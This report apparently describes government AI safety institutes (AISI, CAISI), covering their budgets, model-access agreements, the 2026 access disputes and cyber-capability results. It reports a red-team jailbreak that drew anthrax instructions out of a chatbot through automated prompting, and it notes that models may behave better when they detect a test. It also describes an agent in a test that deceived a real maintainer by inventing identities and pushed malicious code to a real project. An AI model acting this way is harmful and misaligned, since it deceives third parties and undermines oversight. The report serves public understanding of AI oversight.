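# Government AI safety institutes as intermediaries between AI developers and governments

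## The institutes and the job they were given

An AI safety institute is a technical office inside a national government that tests the most capable AI models and explains the results to ministers and officials. Britain founded the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and several other governments followed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

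These offices exist because the company that built a new model holds the evidence about it. The company has the model, its training records and the results of its own safety tests, often well before anybody outside can try the product. A minister deciding whether to warn hospitals or tighten an export rule has none of this, and mostly could not interpret it if the company handed it over. The company also has an interest in the outcome. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, told the New York Times in a report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.

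Governments settled this problem for cars long ago. The US road-safety regulator crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards. The Associated Press drew that comparison in a November 2026 story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), to show how little of the arrangement exists for AI. The institutes test AI systems, analyse the results and publish part of what they find, but they do not prescribe standards.

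The institutes act as intermediaries. They turn technical findings into advice that people without the expertise can use, and both the companies and the government have to trust them. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), judged that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained "highly uncertain" of this. On 30 November 2026, Burnham read out that conclusion, including the qualifier, to a parliamentary committee whose members could not have run any of the tests behind it. Reuters reported his statement in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

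### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced one such model, Mythos, but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including what it does only when someone pushes it to. In one of AISI's evaluations, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. According to The Indian Express, the institute found in spring 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

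*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving harmful help. A "red team" tests them by attacking them. The New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused direct requests. The team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

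Capability and safeguards need separate tests because when a released model refuses a request, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the knowledge or has it behind a filter that a patient attacker will get around. Developers therefore frequently give the American center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the filter was blocking, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

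An *alignment evaluation* tests what a model tends to do, including whether it stays within the task it was given. It is meant to measure ordinary behaviour, so the result is unreliable if the model detects the test and behaves better because of it. Detection does little harm in a capability test, which measures the model's best performance. AISI has made this problem with alignment evaluations a research subject of its own.

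*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still repair or withhold it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also tests models after release. Testing an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, requires no permission. In the summer of 2026 CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

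### The British institute

The New York Times traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, instead traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which operated from April 2023 and which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced its successor, a permanent institute, at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit that November.

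By its own account, as of June 2026, the AI Security Institute is a research organisation within government. It tests leading systems before release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about new capabilities and risks, and funds research into remedies with more than £15 million in grants. Its research subjects include cyber attacks, safeguards, alignment, the control of somewhat misaligned systems, and the use of AI to sway people's views. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

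The staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but far less than a specialist could earn at an AI company. Many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express. The leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May, and by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors. Jade Leung, who had been both chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up these full-time posts at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

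### The American center

The Biden administration placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and the Trump administration kept it there. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it CAISI and gave it six tasks. The first two are to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The next two are to assess American and rival systems and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in the rivals' products. The last two are to coordinate the evaluation work of other federal bodies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and to represent American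 interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments.

This list covers a narrower range of risks than AISI's but includes more on international rivalry. Under the statement, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement omits control and the manipulation of opinion, which are both on the British list. It also gives CAISI a duty to defend American companies against foreign rules, while AISI's list has no equivalent duty for British companies. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's web page under its newest name, still carried the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI" in most places.

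CAISI's position in late 2026 was weak in some respects. The Associated Press story on ABC News reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But on 24 November the center released draft guidance on testing for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means what a model adds to what a person could do without it. The publications that the administration had stopped in June were reports on how named models performed, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

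### The Network

National institutes also work together through a body launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. They cooperate because a model released in California is in use in Seoul and Paris the same day, yet few member countries have a leading developer of their own to approach for early access, and each would otherwise have to invent its own tests. The OECD's entry on AISI lists among its activities work on international standards through the Network and a platform where invited foreign partners can run standardised evaluations. China is not a member, but The Indian Express lists it among the governments that have formed similar institutes.

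### Money, staff and powers

Published figures for the AI Security Institute's budget differ, probably in large part because they cover different periods. The institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, which is presumably a total over several years. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, says the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025. That must also be a multi-year total, since the piece puts the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, lists the sum among the measures in that month's budget.

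The American appropriation is $10 million a year. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. These two totals explain why published ratios differ. At the New York Times's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million. That is almost six times the larger American figure, as Transformer says, and between eight and nine times the smaller one, close to the Associated Press's "one-eighth".

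| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year (AI Security Institute, June 2026); about £360 million, period not given (The Indian Express, May 2026); a further £120 million promised in October 2026 (The Straits Times) | About $10 million a year (The Indian Express, May 2026; ABC News, November 2026); about $15 million in 2026 with a loan (Transformer, July 2026) |
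| Staff | Roughly 100 employees (The Indian Express, May 2026); more than 100 technical staff, with policy and operations teams besides (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's number (Transformer, July 2026) |
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (AI Security Institute, June 2026; same wording on its website on 30 November) | Commerce Department, through NIST; officials recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well (ABC News, November 2026) |
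| Legal powers | No regulatory power (The Indian Express, May 2026) | No regulatory power; tasks not written into law (Transformer, July 2026) |

Neither AISI nor CAISI can approve or ban a model. AISI has no rules that developers must follow, so a developer that disliked its findings could release its model anyway. According to Transformer, nobody in the US federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, does have legal powers, and in 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, but CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision.

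In late June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House procedure allowed. The bill would mainly make it harder for a later administration to dissolve the center or change its tasks. The center's work would stay much the same, and its findings would not be binding.

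### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An office with no power to compel depends on people choosing to use what it tells them. Scholars of science advice had studied such offices, mostly in environmental policy, for years before governments set any up for AI. In the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) described "boundary organizations" as institutions that straddle the shifting divide between politics and science, with principals on both sides who shape their incentives and receive their work. AISI fits this description fairly well. It gives companies a list of weaknesses in their safeguards, which they try to fix, and helps Britain's security agencies prepare for new threats. The workshop report suggested, only as a hypothesis, that serving both sides helps useful knowledge pass between them.

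Three years later, Cash, Clark and colleagues, including Guston, argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2003) that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the information is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on crisis communication, the paper drew on more than 30 case studies. Cash, Clark and four of the same colleagues had given the fullest definitions of the three terms in a 2002 working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*.

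The working paper defines credibility as whether the recipient *perceives* the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, which is slightly different from whether it is technically right. Most recipients of information about AI cannot check it, so they judge it "by proxy", from the experts who took part, the process, and whether the organisation has been right before. They may therefore doubt a sound finding from an unknown office and accept a poor one from a famous office.

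Information is salient when it bears on a choice the recipient faces and arrives in time for it. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. The working paper's example of failure is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because they had little interest in the questions it covered.

Legitimacy depends on whether those affected see the process as unbiased and fair. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question the assessment because it included so few of their scientists and perspectives. An institute that examines commercial products also risks capture, in which it comes to serve the company it examines or the politician who pays for the examination.

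A report can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a health minister has until Friday to decide whether hospitals should disconnect some of their systems before a company releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The institute sends her a careful, independently reviewed report on how well the model answers questions in virology. Nobody disputes its numbers, but she cannot use it because her decision is about hospital software. She could use a report on that subject if it reached her on Wednesday, but if she learned that the company had chosen which results went in, she would have reason to put it aside as well.

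Cash and colleagues add that the three qualities trade off against one another. Involving decision-makers in the work makes the experts more likely to answer the right question, but it also makes outsiders more likely to see the science as distorted by politics. Keeping decision-makers out has the reverse effect. American officials faced this trade-off in the autumn of 2026, when the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official wanted the center's leadership closer to where decisions on AI are made, which is an argument from salience. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared that somebody would alter or mute the center's findings, which is an argument from credibility and legitimacy, and both arguments can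 be correct.

The scheme has limits as a way of measuring advice. Recipients judge all three qualities for themselves, so a minister can accept a report that a company rejects. Cash and colleagues also hold that there is a minimum level of each quality but don't say what it is, which makes it easier to explain why advice failed than to predict that it will. The working paper's cases were water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries, where sceptics can collect some evidence themselves. Neither sceptics nor the institutes can collect any about an unreleased frontier model unless its owner gives them access.

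## How the institutes get access to models

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Each institute negotiates access with developers separately, and a developer can refuse or attach conditions.

### What an agreement contains

The US institute makes a separate agreement with each developer. In August 2024 it signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described both as not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to at least five. The UK's AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and its website lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The British and American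 governments agreed a memorandum with each other on 1 April 2024, but it sets up a partnership between the two institutes, and no company is a party to it (UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, 2024).

The access that developers give varies a good deal. At a minimum, testers can send prompts to a model on the company's own servers and read the answers. Testers can learn something from a model's behaviour alone, but the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that without knowing what is in the training data, they will find it very hard to judge whether the model has dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. NIST and AISI do not mention training data in their announcements about access.

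A more useful form of access is a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Only the developer can supply one, because the filters and monitoring run on its servers. The latest known example is a test whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network. OpenAI's safeguards were disabled throughout, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

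Some developers also share internal information. AISI wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, dates that post to September 2025. This information is most useful when the institute is testing the safeguards themselves. A red team that knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly, while an outsider would have to send thousands of prompts to find them. The red team's results are therefore closer to what a very patient attacker, or one with inside knowledge, could achieve.

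Neither NIST announcement specifies how long before release the testers get a model. In 2024 the US institute was to receive "major new models" before and after their release, and the May 2026 announcement is no more specific. In early September 2026 a spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, the British department that coordinates government, said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week". Taken literally, this means at least part of the testing took place within days of the release. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* pointed out that companies also need to know roughly how long government tests will take, because they have to fit them into their product schedules. If testers get a model two days before launch, they may still find a serious flaw, but the company will have little time to fix it.

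The setting has to be secure, partly because tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon use sensitive government knowledge in their questions and answers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave this sensitivity as the reason only governments can run national security evaluations. CAISI's agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments. According to NIST, evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes.

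The model can also cause harm from inside the test. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people outside the exercise, using internet access that testers had given them to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI wrote that it had since tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It was resuming most of its evaluation work that week, though it had more security work to do. A developer that provides a model with its safeguards off has good reason to ask about these precautions, since any incident will be publicly linked to the company.

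In return, the developer gets a list of weaknesses it can fix, found by people with knowledge it can't get by hiring. In the United States, it also gets a primary point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, a role the secretary of commerce has given to CAISI. Developers will also want their trade secrets protected, which becomes harder as more countries set up institutes and ask for the same access. Tech Policy Press suggested that a secure interface shared by many companies and governments might keep the cost down.

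### What is not public

The announcements leave out most of the key contract terms, including what happens if a developer withdraws and how much say the developer has over what the institute publishes. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations but does not list the models.

The British government has declined to publish such a list. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on which models it could test, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page that republishes parliamentary records.

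Ministers have said more when the answer was flattering. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore hear about many of the models AISI tested but few of those it didn't, so they can't work out what share of the important releases it saw.

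### The missing access of 2024

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had yet to give AISI that access. The fourth, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

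Two company executives gave explanations at the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy every country separately and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clegg's objection is more troubling for AISI because better organisation would not resolve it.

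AISI replied indirectly in its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), where its chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley, with more to follow. This is compatible with what Politico reported, since the one model could have come from one company. It is hard to tell whether the other three had broken a promise, because the Bletchley agreement seems never to have been published in terms precise enough to show what each company had agreed to do, or by when.

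The American memoranda followed four months after Politico's report. They put access before release in writing, at least as an intention, and NIST said that the US institute would give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British one. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both memoranda, which MeriTalk identified as the "previously announced partnerships" in NIST's statement. The new versions reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST has not said which clauses changed, but in 2024 it wrote of safety risks and ways to reduce them, whereas in 2026 it wrote of national security and of giving the government a clear view of international competition in AI, and did not mention the British institute. Nothing in the 2026 announcement suggests that the United States meant its agreements to help Britain get access, though an announcement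 is weak evidence of what a contract contains, and the two institutes were still working together closely on safeguards in the autumn of 2025.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which it described as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to approved American organisations. AISI did not get access, as the Financial Times first reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. That is wrong if Politico's 2024 report was correct, but the exclusion did break with the previous few months, when AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable.

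Anthropic did not give AISI a reason for the decision, according to Bloomberg. The company said in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Some officials in London suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story. A British government source said national security officials feared the start of a trend. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. It did so in August, a couple of months after the United States briefly barred foreigners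 from two of Anthropic's models.

Parliament was also questioning AISI at the time. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until that week, when AISI offered a date on which members would be away. De Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Byrne that month about access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint quotes the same letter as saying that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This careful claim would hold even if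 AISI missed several important models, as long as it tested one at each new level of ability.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller relatives of Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters report on CNA. The official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report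 to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

Bloomberg called this a change of policy, while the American official presented it as the usual practice. Both descriptions could be partly true. The administration may always have wanted to test first, and AISI could still have tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release if the American tests finished early enough. Neither government publishes the order in which it tests models, so outsiders can't check this.

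A request to wait can amount to a refusal when time is short. Suppose a company finishes a model three weeks before its planned launch, and AISI has to wait for American testers to finish with it. If they take two weeks, AISI has one week left. If they take all three, AISI gets the model on the same day as everybody else, and British hospitals and banks get no early warning.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, which left American developers free to give AISI early access again. Reuters' account of the story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. The next day Narayan, by then minister for AI, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of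 models, including Gemini 4 Argon". According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York.

Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, which implies that Britain had never fully lost it. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, as Reuters noted in a story carried by The Indian Express. The established facts are that Anthropic withheld one model from every organisation outside the United States and that the White House made a request, which one unnamed British official confirmed. Nobody has shown publicly that AISI went without Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna because of that request.

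The length of the interruption is also uncertain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, the interruption lasted about 40 days. For part of that time AISI could not have made full use of the models anyway, because it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until the last days of September.

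The evidence that access returned is stronger for some companies than for others. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, whereas Politico's report had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's cooperation became visible on 1 December, when AISI published its tests of the two Astra models. AISI said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI and Anthropic published a joint review in October, but it concerned Mythos 5, which AISI had tested in July. Narayan did not say whether AISI now had access to Mythos 5.1.

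### Dependence on the company and on its government

In the spring of 2024, AISI depended on developers' willingness to give it access. They hesitated for commercial and practical reasons, such as the effort of serving many governments. AISI could ease these concerns by hiring better testers, finding flaws the companies had missed and showing that it could keep information confidential. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing details of their safeguards and writing publicly about how useful the work had been. AISI seems to have earned most of the improvement in access by doing its work well.

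In September 2026, access also depended on the US government, and technical skill was of little use in securing it. OpenAI had given AISI its most powerful model only weeks before the White House asked the company to wait. No test result would have made it sensible for an American company to ignore such a request from its own government, so the remedy had to be diplomatic. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph's account in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and the King's gathering helped bring the parties together.

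CAISI also needs the same companies' consent, but it doesn't have this second problem with American models because it is part of the developers' home government. Most other institutes are in AISI's position or a weaker one, with less money and a shorter history of working with the companies. Clegg's 2024 remark showed where this could lead. If developers treat the American institute as their main partner, the other institutes' access depends partly on US relations with its allies at the time.

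Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the longer term, the government plans to reduce this reliance by building up British technology. In June it put its investment in "sovereign" AI at £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. That may make Britain a more useful partner, but it is unlikely to produce a frontier developer soon, so AISI will keep testing mostly American models for the foreseeable future.

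### Whether voluntary access makes an institute soft

An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its current one. The company doesn't need to threaten to withhold access, because both sides know that access is a favour. One would expect the institute to phrase its criticism gently, or to choose tests whose results the company can accept.

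The choice of tests is probably a more serious worry than gentle wording, because readers are less able to notice that a test was never run. Evaluators interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that current evaluation practice suits companies better than it suits regulators or the public. Commercial incentives inside the large technology companies favour tests of performance and of safety problems that could damage a company's reputation. AISI's work on safeguards is valuable, but it fits this description to some extent, because it gives companies a list of fixable weaknesses that they would willingly pay a consultant to find.

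The best evidence that AISI is not soft on developers is its treatment of Mythos 5, the model behind the incident of July 2026, because the published findings were unflattering to Anthropic. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published a fuller review, which Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. In AISI's follow-up tests, it often carried on after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

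Two things weaken the example. The incident took place in AISI's own test, so the institute had to account for its own conduct as well as the model's, and staying silent would have been very risky because the story could have come out another way. Anthropic also took part in the publication, so the case doesn't show what AISI would do with a finding that a developer wanted to suppress.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI within weeks of the institute's first report on Mythos 5. The American government's wishes explain the timing better than a desire to punish the institute does, since Anthropic withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States and was publishing jointly with AISI in October.

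If institutes had legal power to demand models, access would no longer be a favour from developers. The usual objection is that compulsion would make cooperation slower and more limited. A statute has to define what a company must hand over, and a company forced to comply will tend to have its lawyers read that definition narrowly and provide nothing more. Much of what AISI now receives would be hard to define in law. A statute could require access to a model, but it is harder to see how it could require a company's engineers to explain over the phone which of their filters they trust least. De Zoete described AISI as being in "daily conversation" with developers, and NIST said that CAISI's agreements were written to be flexible enough to keep up with a fast-changing technology.

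The argument that a legal requirement would make companies less cooperative has some merit, but it is weaker than its supporters claim. Voluntary cooperation was slow and limited in the spring of 2024. Companies could still offer more than a legal minimum, and many would have good reasons to, since they would want their flaws found before attackers find them. The main risk is a loss of goodwill, and nobody knows how large that risk is because neither Britain nor the United States has tried compulsion.

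The British government has shown little wish to give AISI statutory powers. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether it planned to, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where they are used, and made no commitment, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The government gave much the same reply in October 2025, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

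A British law would have done little to counter the White House's request. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal order and the wishes of their own government. Britain's strongest sanction would presumably be to keep a model off the British market, where Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 anyway.

### Routes that do not need consent

An institute can also test models without their owners' permission. In February 2025, when the government renamed AISI, a minister told parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). This is easiest with open-weight models, because the institute can download the files, run them on its own machines and remove the safeguards itself. The company need not know about the test, and Washington can't ask it to delay. CAISI has assessed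 Chinese models this way.

The drawback is that open-weight models trail the frontier. On tests of cyber ability, AISI found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute with no cooperation from any developer could therefore give its ministers a fair idea of what the best models could do roughly half a year before. This information is useful, and becomes more useful as the gap narrows, but cyber abilities can change a lot in half a year. AISI said in December that the progress since April alone was striking. The institute's findings would also come too late to change the release, because nobody can recall a model's files once people have downloaded them.

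Institutes can also test closed models after release, through the same interface that customers use. AISI did this in April 2024, during the dispute over access, when it tested publicly available models and found that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. Such tests show what the public is exposed to but reveal less about what a model could do without its filters. Institutes cannot run them when a company releases a model only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

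Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model against the developer's wishes under the EU's AI Act, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has. It may do so when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission open a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding access.

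This power reduces dependence on the developer much more than dependence on the developer's government. It also applies late in a model's life. The Act covers companies that put models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before market release. The Commission can therefore compel access to a model that Europeans are already using, but it probably can't demand access to one that a company has reserved for American customers. In the weeks before a release, when a finding can still change what the company does, European officials need the developer's consent for access, much as AISI does.

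## What the institutes test and how sure the results are

An institute can answer some of a minister's questions about a model more firmly than others. Capability results are the easiest to state plainly, because completing a task even once shows that a model can do it. Safeguard results depend on how skilled and patient the attackers were. Alignment results are the hardest to state plainly, because they concern how a model usually behaves, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

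### Capability

AISI tests cyber capability by giving a model a computer with hacking tools, a target, an instruction to attack it and a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The smaller tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. AISI used 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any expert-level exercises. In April 2026 AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

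A real attack strings dozens of such steps together across many machines, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. The 32-step attack on a corporate network takes place in one of these ranges, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must progress from reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do the same.

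Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI published both results in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

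An official may infer from this that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. The range had no defenders and no penalties for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company, so AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs are too few to show that the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a doubling of ability. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent will quite often succeed 3 times in ten, and quite often 6 times.

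A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 of 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 of 10, it comes to 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap from 31 to 60 per cent.

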